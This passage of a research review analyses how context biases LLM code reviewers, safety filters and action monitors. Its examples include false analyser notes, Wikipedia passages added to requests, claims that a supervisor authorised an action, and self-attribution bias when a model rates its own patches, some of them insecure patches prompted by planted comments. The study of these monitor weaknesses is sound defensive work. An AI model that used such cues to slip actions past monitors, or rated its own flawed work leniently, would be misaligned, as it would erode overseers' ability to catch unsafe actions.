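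| GPT-5.2 | 90.1% | 86.0% | 0.21 | −1.18 | 1.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 63.5% | 0.27 | −0.48 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 80.0% | 0.55 | −1.11 | 1.83 |

The last column shows what a pure threshold shift would do. A small shift changes the hit rate and the false alarm rate in proportion to the heights of the two bell curves at the threshold. Dividing one height by the other gives

ΔFPR / ΔR ≈ e^(−c·d′)

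When d′ is 0, the two curves coincide and the ratio is 1 wherever the threshold lies. A detector that can't tell the two kinds of code apart will therefore always show a slope of one, whether context moves its threshold or just makes it flag more at random. Five of the eight models have a d′ so close to 0 that their expected ratios lie between 0.93 and 1.04. The pooled slope of 0.994 shows that context did not turn these models into good detectors, but it provides almost no evidence about whether context could make a good detector worse.

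Relying on context is also easier to defend when a model can barely tell vulnerable code from safe code. When Llama 4 flags a function, the odds that the function is vulnerable rise by a factor of only 0.913/0.908, or about 1.005. An earlier scan that was even slightly better than chance would deserve more weight than the model's reading of the code.

Only 14 of the study's 48 combinations raised hits by more than false alarms, and none of those 14 involved a commercial model. The formula also explains this finding. All three commercial models already flagged most of the code, so c was negative, and lowering the threshold further was bound to add more false alarms than hits. Shahriar and colleagues instead count the finding as poor performance by the commercial models.

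Claude and Gemini discriminate well enough to allow a slightly better test of the threshold account, and their results support it better than the pooled slope does. When the earlier verdict changed from SAFE to VULNERABLE, Claude's hits rose by 28.1 points and its false alarms by 32.4. The ratio of false alarms to hits was 1.16, compared with an expected 1.14, and d′ was about 0.25 under both labels. When the checks changed from passed to failed, Gemini's hits rose by 7.8 points and its false alarms by 16.1. Those increases are far from equal, but d′ stayed at about 0.6, as it should if only the threshold moved.

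The framing results fit a pure threshold shift less well. For GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, d′ was lower under all four framings than in the neutral condition, averaging 0.15 compared with 0.34. It averaged about 0.27 under the author and earlier-result contexts. This is only weak evidence that framing reduces discrimination as well as shifting the threshold, because with 435 functions in each group a single d′ can be off by about 0.2 either way, and all twelve framing comparisons depend on the same three neutral runs.

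Mistral is a clearer exception. When the prompt asked it to verify compliance, it flagged 66.2% of the vulnerable functions and 81.0% of the fixed ones, a difference much too large for chance. It is unclear why that wording had this effect. Liu and Gao found in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) that a change in willingness to flag also can't, alone, explain the results for false claims about specific checks.

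### Why the detectors do so badly

Models also discriminated poorly in other experiments, even when written reasoning was allowed. The paper that introduced PrimeVul, *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), found that GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on the pairs. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) allowed newer models up to 32,768 tokens of output. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, GPT-5.2 flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the fixed one in only 8% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 9%. On a larger mixed set, GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs. Of the 68 models they tested, 64 gave both versions the same answer more often than expected by chance, so verdicts depended largely on the code the two versions share.

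The test is hard partly because a single function may not contain the information needed to judge it. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) gives two PrimeVul examples where the answer depends on code elsewhere in the program. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from three other collections and found none that a reviewer could judge without more context. A reviewer with access to the whole repository could look up the missing code and might then rely less on the author's name.

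Vulnerable and fixed versions of a function can sometimes be told apart, though. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the models' internal values, and it typically scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one in 78% of pairs of similar length. In their written verdicts, six of the models did so only 50% to 57% of the time. The classifier did little better than chance on fixes that remove code, so it may have learned to recognise the code that a fix adds. Cichoń and Dmitruk also cite a system of several AI agents that first write down how the code is supposed to behave. It judged both versions correctly in 64% of the 435 pairs that Shahriar and colleagues used.

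### What a more discriminating detector could show

A detector like that could separate the two explanations. At a d′ of 2, a threshold half a standard deviation above the midpoint should give about 0.4 extra false alarms per extra hit, and a threshold half a standard deviation below it should give about 2.7. Lost discrimination could be told apart from both, because hits could fall while false alarms rose. With eight weak detectors, all of these possibilities produce nearly the same line.

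*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested whether two Qwen models judged a mathematical solution differently after an earlier exchange in which they had checked and repaired another one. Without that exchange, the models caught about 90% of faulty solutions and wrongly flagged 19% and 23% of correct ones, for a d′ (the ability to tell faulty solutions from correct ones) of about 2. With it, false alarms fell by 2.8 and 3.5 percentage points, while the share of faulty solutions caught fell by only 0.3 and 1.6 points. The threshold for flagging a solution (c) rose with no detectable change in d′, although the experiment was only half as sensitive to changes in d′ as to changes in c.

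The two rates moved by clearly unequal amounts, but a moved threshold is still the best explanation, so a slope of one is the wrong thing to look for in a good detector. We don't yet know whether an author's name or a sentence about delays would also leave such a detector's discrimination intact. Running the thirteen prompts on the multi-agent system with the 435 PrimeVul pairs could answer this.

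## False assurances and false alarms from analysis tools

A judge can confirm a label such as SAFE from an earlier scan only by auditing the whole function, which it already had to do. It can verify a more specific claim, such as "this length is checked on line 12", by reading that line. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, produce many specific claims like this, and developers pass them to language models as evidence. Some of the claims are wrong, and a model that reads the cited line could notice the error.

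### One function and four notes

Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser for C and C++ so that they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation, it lists the conditions that hold whenever the program gets there ("holds here") and anything the function fails to guarantee ("concern"). Take an invented function that returns an item from a table of n numbers:

```c
1  int get_item(int *table, int n, int i) {
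2      if (i >= n)
3          return -1;
4      return table[i];
5  }
```

Line 2 rejects positions past the end of the table, but a negative i gets through, and line 4 then reads memory in front of the table. Changing line 2 to `if (i < 0 || i >= n)` fixes the flaw. Notes about line 4 could look like this:

| Version of the function | Kind of note | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | True | Holds here: i < n. Concern: i may be negative. |
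| Vulnerable | False assurance | Holds here: i < n; i >= 0 is checked before this access (line 3). |
| Patched | True | Holds here: i >= 0 and i < n. |
| Patched | False alarm | Concern: i may be negative. |

Reading line 3, which contains only `return -1;`, is enough to refute the assurance, and reading line 2 of the patched version is enough to refute the alarm. Here, "false alarm" means a false note from the tool, not a wrong verdict from the judge.

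The models' prompt included a legend describing the analysis as exact for the function's own code, so a model that believed a false note was partly doing what the prompt suggested.

### True notes as the baseline

For the experiment, Liu and Gao split 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions into four non-overlapping sets and ran 16,572 audits. The pairs came from PrimeVul, the dataset also used for the C and C++ results on author names and scan labels. They tested eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, mostly with the built-in reasoning mode switched off, but still prompted every model to reason step by step before giving its verdict.

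The main set has 187 pairs. There were six conditions:

- no notes
- all the analyser's true notes
- true notes about the operations that the fix affects
- true notes about other operations
- a false assurance that the missing check exists
- a false alarm that the added check is missing

The false assurance can appear only with vulnerable code and the false alarm only with patched code. The study compares each false note with true notes about the same operations, so the mere presence of notes can't explain a difference.

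All the true notes together raised accuracy by two percentage points (95% interval −3 to +7). Limiting them to the operations that the fix affects raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points, which could be chance, and notes about other operations had no effect. The notes may have helped so little because the models could already detect most of what was in them. In a preliminary test on short Python programs, all 337 of DeepSeek Chat's claims that could be checked against the program's structure were correct.

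### What false notes did to the verdicts

These are the results for the first four configurations, on the functions that had both true and false notes:

| Configuration | Vulnerable functions flagged: true notes | With false assurance | Patched functions cleared: true notes | With false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
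| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

When given false assurances, DeepSeek Chat missed ten flaws that it had caught with true notes and caught one that it had missed. V4 Pro's drop was about as large but was measured on only 29 functions. Flash and Qwen Plus flagged most code regardless of the notes, and false assurances barely affected them. In a later run with seven more models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each dropped 19 points, and two Qwen3.7 models dropped 13 and 14.

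Part of these drops may come from losing a useful hint, because the true notes on vulnerable code often point out the missing check. Relevant true notes raised DeepSeek Chat's detection by about 6 points over no notes, though that gain was not significant. If the same gain applied to these functions, a false assurance lowered the model's detection by only about 5 points compared with no notes.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. With them, DeepSeek Chat cleared eight more patched functions and still cleared all those it had cleared without them. Its answers suggest that the alarms helped by prompting it to check the code. It typically looked at the operation named in the alarm, found the supposedly missing check, quoted it and called the alarm a false positive. After an assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on to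 other operations.

### Whether the models looked

A keyword search found that DeepSeek Chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. This search was better validated than the one for consequence notices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Liu and Gao compared it with labels from two language models on 80 answers, and one of the researchers labelled 20 of those answers by hand. The search rarely flagged a dispute where there was none, but it missed about a quarter of the real ones. Corrected for the misses, the dispute rates based on the two models' labels were 70% to 81% for answers with false alarms and 43% to 50% for those with false assurances.

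Qwen Plus did the reverse, disputing false assurances more often (45%) than false alarms (36%). When it disputed an assurance, its verdict was right in 35 of 37 cases. This fits the idea that checking protects a model, but a model that had already found the flaw would also be more likely to dispute the assurance.

Assurances may be harder to refute than alarms. A judge can refute an alarm by finding the relevant check, but to refute an assurance it may have to establish that no such check exists anywhere in the function. Language models are bad at noticing what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight judge designs on clinical notes with a known error. The judges scored the flawed note below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an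 omission (guessing would give 50%).

Liu and Gao tested this explanation by asking DeepSeek Chat, in a separate call, to check each claim against the code. It refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms, so it could usually refute both kinds when asked. The assurances cited a line, which probably made them easier to refute than a bare statement that the input is safe. Difficulty may still explain some of the gap. On 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the patched functions but only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

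In the same test, DeepSeek Chat called 45% of the true concerns false, compared with 2% of the true assurances. Its high rate of disputing false alarms therefore partly reflects a general tendency to reject alarms, as well as an ability to identify the false ones.

### A measure that follows the direction of the claim

Accuracy is a poor measure of deference in models that already flag nearly everything, since neither kind of false note has much room to move their verdicts toward its claim. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts toward what it claimed:

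Δ(assurance) = P(safe, with false assurance) − P(safe, with true notes), on vulnerable functions

Δ(alarm) = P(vulnerable, with false alarm) − P(vulnerable, with true notes), on patched functions

A = Δ(assurance) − Δ(alarm)

When A is positive, false assurances pull verdicts toward their claim more than false alarms do. The researchers devised the measure after seeing the first four configurations, where A averaged +0.13. They then wrote down their prediction and planned analysis before running seven new models. That document fixed the models, the data and the analysis script, but no outside party recorded its date.

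The prediction held, with an average A of +0.16 (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24). False assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, and false alarms *lowered* the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6 points. A was positive for six of the seven models. The exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged 79% of functions when the notes were true, and neither kind of false note changed that rate.

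These seven models judged the same 187 pairs as the first four, so the result generalises to other models but remains untested on other code. On 300 new pairs, false assurances lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection by 6 points, which was not significant. Qwen Plus, which had seemed unaffected, lost a significant 11 points. With the two sets pooled, each model lost about 8 points. The 300 pairs included no false alarms, so they can't confirm the asymmetry between false assurances and false alarms.

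### Willingness to flag and willingness to check

False alarms reduced the share of patched functions that DeepSeek Chat wrongly flagged from 33% to 21%. This conflicts with Shahriar and colleagues' conclusion that context only makes a model more or less willing to flag code, which would mean that an alarm should make it flag more. They based that conclusion on hits and wrongly flagged functions rising almost equally. If a false assurance cut DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 75% to 64% by raising its threshold for flagging, an equal shift in the other direction would have raised the share of patched functions it wrongly flagged to about 45%.

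Regrouping the same four rates makes the difference clearer. True notes on vulnerable code and false alarms on patched code both describe the check as missing, while false assurances and true notes on patched code both describe it as present:

| What the notes claim about the check | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 75% | 21% | 1.5 | +0.07 |
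| Present | 64% | 33% | 0.8 | +0.04 |

The threshold barely differs between the rows, but DeepSeek Chat discriminates much better when the notes describe the check as missing. If every answer contains a verdict, A can be found by subtracting the share of patched functions flagged from the hit rate in each row, then taking the difference between the two results. Here that is 54 points minus 31, or 23.

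The calculation is rough because the true notes also contain other facts about the code, and because with 83 vulnerable and 67 patched functions, each d′ could be off by about 0.4 either way. But the other three configurations in the earlier table also have a higher d′ when the notes describe the check as missing. An alarm seems to send the model to the right line, where the code shows whether the check is missing.

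DeepSeek Chat wrongly flagged fewer patched functions after false alarms, but true concerns did not reduce its detection of real flaws. General suspicion of alarms would not produce this pattern, because it would reduce correct flags as well as wrong ones. Both fell when the label VULNERABLE made GPT-5.2 flag less.

Both accounts can be right about different kinds of context. A bare label doesn't point the model to anything specific to check, so the model can do little except adjust how much evidence it requires. The willingness account explains that case well and can also explain why false assurances reduce detection, but it can't explain why false alarms made models clear more patched code or why models disputed alarms so much more often.

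However, the two experiments differed in answer format as well as in their cues. Shahriar and colleagues asked for the verdict first, which left no room for written checking beforehand, while Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. Nobody has yet compared bare labels and specific claims on the same functions with the same answer format.

### Evidence from other tools and tasks

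False claims of safety don't always mislead AI code reviewers. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested eight models, including frontier ones, on 100 short vulnerable programs with comments falsely saying the code had been reviewed and approved. It found no significant effect on any model, though a test of that size could easily miss a drop of five points.

Studies of AI agents suggest that models also accept quiet errors from tools other than code analysers. In Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so explicit errors raised the rate by about 65 points and wrong values by about 32.

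*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with altered output from a search engine, a summarising assistant and a calculator-like code executor. The models repeated a plausible false search result in 68% of cases, and in 56% of cases where they had answered the question correctly without searching. Some models' reasoning cast doubt on the result or even included the right answer, but they still gave the user the false one. The models also accepted wrong numbers much more often from the code executor than from the user. These false values were neither assurances nor alarms, so the results show deference to tools but not the asymmetry between false assurances and false alarms.

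The reassuring result about false alarms may also depend on how easy they were to refute, since the check that made the code safe was in the function the model was reading. Real scanners often raise false alarms because the reason the code is safe is hard to see or is in another file. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 real alerts about C and C++ projects and asked whether each was genuine. With a single prompt, it identified only 36.4% of the false ones. As an agent that could search the project's files, it identified 95.5%, mostly because it could follow the code across files and work in several steps. In the wider study, which also covered Java code and other models, the setups that dismissed the most false alerts sometimes also dismissed real vulnerabilities.

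## Harmless documents, stated purposes and useful explanations in safety screening

A code scanner's note is at least about the code under review, but chatbots often add text to the prompt that has no bearing on whether a request is safe. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a search step finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. A safety filter that screens the whole prompt reads those documents too.

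### Wikipedia passages added to a request

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five filters on the same requests with and without such documents. Three were versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The other two were OpenAI's general-purpose models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers gave Llama Guard's instructions and set to low reasoning effort. The 6,795 harmful requests came from seven benchmarks, and the researchers used a keyword search to find five matching passages from English Wikipedia for each request.

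The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3% for the most stable filter to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On average, 72% of these changes were from unsafe to safe, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of that rise. Nine in ten of its changes were new misses, which raised its miss rate by about 19 points.

The researchers also had the filters judge 54,179 answers from eight models. They kept each answer fixed and added the passages only to the request shown with it. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts on average. gpt-oss-20b had the second-lowest rate of changed verdicts on requests but the highest on answers.

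Nobody had labelled the answers as safe or harmful beforehand, so the researchers read 150 of the cases where the verdict changed and found that 64% had changed for the worse. They conclude that the passages often make filters miss harmful answers. But they read 200 changed cases in all, including 50 answers to harmless requests, and in 46.5% of the 200 the verdict had gone from safe to unsafe. The passages therefore changed verdicts in both directions, and some of the new errors must have been false alarms.

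For most filters, adding one passage changed nearly as many verdicts as adding ten. The number of passages had more effect on the direction of the changes. With one passage, new misses made up 50% of Llama Guard 3's changes on harmful requests and 55% of Llama Guard 4's, so corrections nearly cancelled them out. With ten passages, new misses made up 75% and 95%. Random Wikipedia passages also changed verdicts, less often than relevant passages for three filters and more often for two.

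### Benign-context bias

She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests from two benchmarks that measure how often models wrongly refuse. The filters changed about 14% of their verdicts on these requests, but only a third of the changes were from right to wrong, so false alarms fell. The researchers call this a *benign-context bias*. Harmless text makes the filter more likely to answer "safe", so it misses more harmful requests and wrongly flags fewer harmless ones.

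A raised threshold would explain why hits and false alarms both fell, but it could only change verdicts from unsafe to safe. The published averages imply that about 2% of the harmful requests and perhaps 5% of the harmless ones changed from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, although the filters ran at temperature 0. The rest suggest that the passages also made the verdicts noisier, which would leave the filters less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

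The researchers offer two possible explanations for the bias. Filters may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or they may default to "safe" when a more complicated prompt makes them uncertain. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because all the passages came from Wikipedia. A test using passages of the same length from an extremist forum could, since those passages should increase flags if association is the cause and reduce them if uncertainty is.

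Extra text can also make a filter flag too much. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models given a moderation policy with examples. Replacing "prototypical" examples with "contextual" ones raised the share of random posts flagged by Gemma 3 from 28.1% to 55.1% and by Llama 4 from 23.1% to 49.2%. Human annotators flagged 2.4% of the same posts. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% with every kind of example.

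### Explaining words the judge does not know

Some context should change a judge's verdict. For example, a judge can't assess a request that depends on slang it has never seen unless the context explains the slang. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges use such explanations. Ten were general-purpose models and three were purpose-built safety filters.

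Their main test set, NovelPrompts, has 61 harmful and 133 harmless requests in English. Each mentions slang or an event from after July 2024, close to the end of many of the judges' training data. Annotators wrote a short explanation for each. One says that "learn Chinese" is a taunt aimed at underperforming athletes, implying that they will end up playing in China. The study measures *context-sensitivity* as

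S = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ + eᵢ, p) ≠ f(xᵢ, p)]

Here xᵢ is a request, eᵢ its explanation, p the safety policy and f the judge's verdict. The bracket equals 1 if the explanation changes the verdict and 0 otherwise, so S is the share of the N verdicts that change.

S counts changes for both better and worse, so the researchers also report F1, a score that combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct. The explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3's score fell slightly. With the explanations, Command A and Llama 3.1 70B, two of the weaker judges, scored close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. F1 doesn't show whether a judge improved by missing less or by raising fewer false alarms.

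Explaining local terms did not consistently help judges on a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Alloula and colleagues explain the difference from the first set in Bayesian terms: the more certain a judge already is about what a request means, the less an explanation changes its belief. The judges probably knew most of the local terms already. In both sets, verdicts changed more often on requests with rarer words.

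The exceptions were common words with new meanings. In one request, "LeBron" was a sexual euphemism, and the explanation changed 38% of verdicts even though every judge must have known the name.

The researchers also shuffled the explanations, so that each request was paired with an explanation written for another. F1 hardly changed, and they conclude that judges are robust to irrelevant context. But F1 can stay stable when individual verdicts change, if the changes cancel out. The judges whose verdicts changed most with the right explanations also tended to change most with the wrong ones, and NVIDIA's Nemotron filter changed most in all four comparisons. S therefore partly measures general instability, and subtracting the rate of change under irrelevant explanations would give a better measure.

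### When the safety policy changes

The judges should base their verdicts on the written policy, but removing it changed their accuracy by at most about two points. They had apparently learned a similar policy in training and applied that instead.

Alloula and colleagues then tried two altered policies. One treated all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other treated any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even neutral information. On the multilingual set, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe items and on unsafe items) fell from 67.2% to 57.5% under the first policy and to 54.1% under the second. The losses were smaller in the other tests, and in two cases accuracy rose slightly.

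The judges could follow an unfamiliar policy when it didn't conflict with their training. Most scored above 95% under a policy that declared any mention of a ball sport unsafe. The researchers then applied this sports policy to the multilingual set, where every request should pass under it, however harmful. The Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya still got 15% to 45% of the requests wrong. A company with unusual rules would count that as a failure, but an attacker who could edit the policy would also find such a judge harder to disable.

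The altered policies changed more than twice as many verdicts when the prompt replaced the word "unsafe" with a choice between "category 1" and "category 2", keeping the same definitions. Accuracy was also higher in eight of ten comparisons. In one of the other two, where judges applied the stricter policy to multilingual requests shown with their answers, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

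*SafePyramid* (2026), which tests how well systems apply policies supplied in the prompt, found that ten frontier models and five configurable filters were also unreliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined new concepts.

### Claims of authorisation

Users and agents can also explain why a request is acceptable, such as "this is for a security class" or "my manager approved it". *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) found phrases such as "authorized" or "as instructed" in 27 of 31 cases where a judge missed a harm. It also found them in 22 of 61 cases from a different set. But such phrases are common, and neither count shows that they caused the misses.

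Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, ran a controlled test of claims of authorisation, which are similar to stated purposes. Nine small open-weight monitors judged 754 harmful and 971 harmless prompts from WildGuard, and 250 unsafe and 250 safe agent actions from the ATBench benchmark. They judged each item once alone and once after a note saying that a supervisor had reported the action as authorised and within policy.

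On WildGuard, the note raised the average miss rate from 16% to 30% and cut false alarms from 49% to 27%. On ATBench, misses rose from 53% to 74% and false alarms fell from 28% to 14%. The table shows three of the monitors, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates:

| Monitor | Test set | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | WildGuard | 10.6% → 43.0% | 50.9% → 9.4% | 1.23 → 1.49 | −0.64 → +0.57 |
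| Qwen2.5-32B | WildGuard | 12.2% → 26.7% | 41.4% → 19.1% | 1.38 → 1.50 | −0.47 → +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 15.0% → 25.0% | 33.1% → 20.5% | 1.47 → 1.50 | −0.30 → +0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ATBench | 33.3% → 95.1% | 35.7% → 4.0% | 0.80 → 0.10 | −0.03 → +1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ATBench | 57.9% → 77.1% | 24.4% → 9.7% | 0.49 → 0.56 | +0.45 → +1.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ATBench | 33.7% → 52.5% | 42.1% → 20.5% | 0.62 → 0.76 | −0.11 → +0.44 |

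On WildGuard, the threshold rose for all nine monitors and d′ fell for none. This is better evidence for a pure threshold shift than the code-review results, because most of these monitors could tell harmful from harmless prompts reasonably well. The clear exception is Gemma on ATBench, which approved about 95% of unsafe actions and 96% of safe ones with the note, so it had almost stopped distinguishing them.

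The monitors' instructions may have made the effect larger. The monitors had to judge whether the action was "safe and authorized", and an item without the note usually contains no information about authorisation. That might explain why the monitors refused so many harmless prompts at first, and why a claim of authorisation changed their judgments so much.

### Alarming facts and acceptable settings

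Information about the user can also make an ordinary request dangerous. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) paired requests with user profiles, such as a question about starting a fire quickly from someone with a record of arson. For the harmless versions, they replaced the profile with an ordinary one. Three versions of Llama Guard flagged only 4.4%, 4.5% and 5.8% of the harmful pairings, and 10.3%, 13.5% and 5.6% of the harmless ones.

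These filters made almost no use of the profiles. The higher rates for harmless pairings may reflect a different mix of requests, since there were 1,507 harmful pairings and 429 harmless ones. Llama Guard was also built to recognise harmful content, not risks to a particular person. Knowing the user's circumstances did affect safety ratings in *Safe for Whom?*, where evaluators who knew the circumstances of highly vulnerable users rated chatbot advice 3 out of 7, while those who didn't rated the same advice 5.

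In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave each harmful-looking query one setting that made it acceptable and another that did not, and found that the setting strongly affected people's judgments. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page lists results for seven language models on 450 queries, each in two settings. The models agreed with the majority of about 21 human raters on 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of items. Sun and colleagues report that mismatches were especially notable for commercial models in safe settings, meaning those models objected to requests people considered acceptable.

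### When a stated purpose counts as evidence

Suppose a filter screens questions about how a piece of malware avoids detection, and one in five comes from someone who means harm. The odds of harm are then 1 to 4. Some users add "I'm a security researcher". How much this should change the filter's verdict depends on the *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(statement | harmful user) / P(statement | harmless user)

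By Bayes' rule, the statement multiplies the odds of harm by this ratio, so it is reassuring only if harmless users make it more often than harmful ones. The shares here are invented:

| Situation | Harmful users who make the statement | Harmless users who make it | LR | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few harmful users think of it | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | 8% |
| Both groups use it equally | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |
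| Harmful users learn that it works | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| The filter checks a credential | 0.3% | 30% | 1/100 | 0.2% |

A credential stays informative because it is hard to fake, but anyone can type the sentence, so the first situation is unlikely to last. If the filter is more lenient when the sentence is present, harmful users have a reason to add it, and the same words can become a sign of harm.

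The same reasoning gives a rough measure of how much weight a monitor placed on the supervisor's note, as Bayes' rule did for stated base rates. If a note divides the odds of harm by k, a monitor that weighs evidence correctly should demand k times as much evidence from the item before flagging it. Under the bell-curve model, an item exactly at the threshold is e^(c·d′) times as likely to be harmful as harmless, before counting how common harmful items are. Comparing that figure without the note (1) and with it (2) gives

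k = e^(c₂d′₂ − c₁d′₁)

On WildGuard, k is about 5 for Gemma, 2.3 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.7 for Llama. Gemma therefore behaved as if the note came with harmless requests five times as often as with harmful ones. In the experiment, the note came with both equally often, so the right value was 1, although the monitors had no information about this. In deployment, the right value depends on who can write the note.

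A filter can also rely less on the purpose of a request by checking the content of the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on OpenAI's safety training, grades whether an answer breaks the content policy separately from whether the request seemed benign, dual-use or malicious.

### Checked and unchecked claims

A verified claim should count for much more than a bare one. Hu tested this on 40 borderline actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. These are the approval rates for five of the eleven monitors:

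| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Bare claim | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

All eleven monitors approved bare claims nearly as often as verified ones, with rates within six points of each other. Four of the five in the table became more cautious when the note marked the claim as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B instead approved almost everything once the word "authorized" appeared. The "unverified" version of the note also cut Llama's approval of 16 plainly safe actions from 70% to 40%. That version also attributed the claim to a planning agent, which may account for part of its effect.

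A warning that a claim is unverified can be lost before it reaches the monitor. When Hu had five models compress notes with such warnings for an agent's memory, the models dropped the warning in 36% to 90% of cases. With the warning intact, three monitors approved 0% to 5% of risky actions and refused 47% to 100% of safe ones. After the notes passed through a full chain with a summariser and a memory step, the monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions and stopped refusing safe ones.

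Facts the system observes itself avoid this problem, as long as the party under review can't alter them. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes 24 scenarios in which a change in circumstances makes a normally harmless action harmful. Llama Guard 4, which was given only the action, caught none of them. A general-purpose model that was also given the current state of the system caught all 24, with no false alarms. The two judges were different models, so access to the state may not explain the whole gap. The paper also treats the perfect score as an upper bound, because the judge received the same cues about the state as the agent.

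## The agent's explanations and the monitor's own earlier turns

A coding agent may review its own patch before anyone merges it, and an agent that operates a computer may rate the risk of what it has just done. The easiest way to build such a check is to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, which also saves computation because the model has already processed the text. The monitor then has its own earlier turns as context. A separate monitor often reads the agent's explanation of its work. Both kinds of context present the work favourably, but they don't always make the verdict more lenient.

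### The same action in three places

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some marked as the user's and some as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a monitor's rating of an action depends on which turn contains it. They used three formats:

- a new conversation, where the action appears in the user's turn as an unlabelled proposal (the baseline)
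- an earlier turn of the model's own, after which the user asks for a rating
- the same turn as the rating, so that the model writes the action and then scores it

The study covers ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the coding tests, models wrote patches for real issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark whose software tests show whether a patch works. They then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. In a second version, comments planted in the code had led the models to write insecure patches, and the models rated each patch's risk or decided whether to approve it. The computer-use tests include 200 fixed scenarios, about half of them phishing or scam emails, and a simulated office where the model can leak confidential documents.

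Khullar and colleagues say a model shows self-attribution bias when it rates something more favourably in either of its own turns than in the baseline. They found it in every model, though not in every combination of model and task. Rewording the baseline, for instance by asking for an objective judgment, made little difference.

### Wrong code gains more than right code

In a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly. They did so less well when the patch was in the model's own turn:

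| Where the patch appears | AUROC | Equivalent d′ | Failing patches caught if 5% of working ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | 3.3 | 95% |
| Earlier turn of the model's own | 0.92 | 2.0 | 63% |
| Same turn as the rating | 0.89 | 1.7 | 54% |

The AUROC values come from the study. The last two columns follow from them, assuming the ratings form bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the monitor goes from missing one in twenty failing patches to missing nearly half.

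AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working patches, so some failing patches caught up with or overtook working ones. Moving the threshold or raising every rating equally would not have lowered AUROC.

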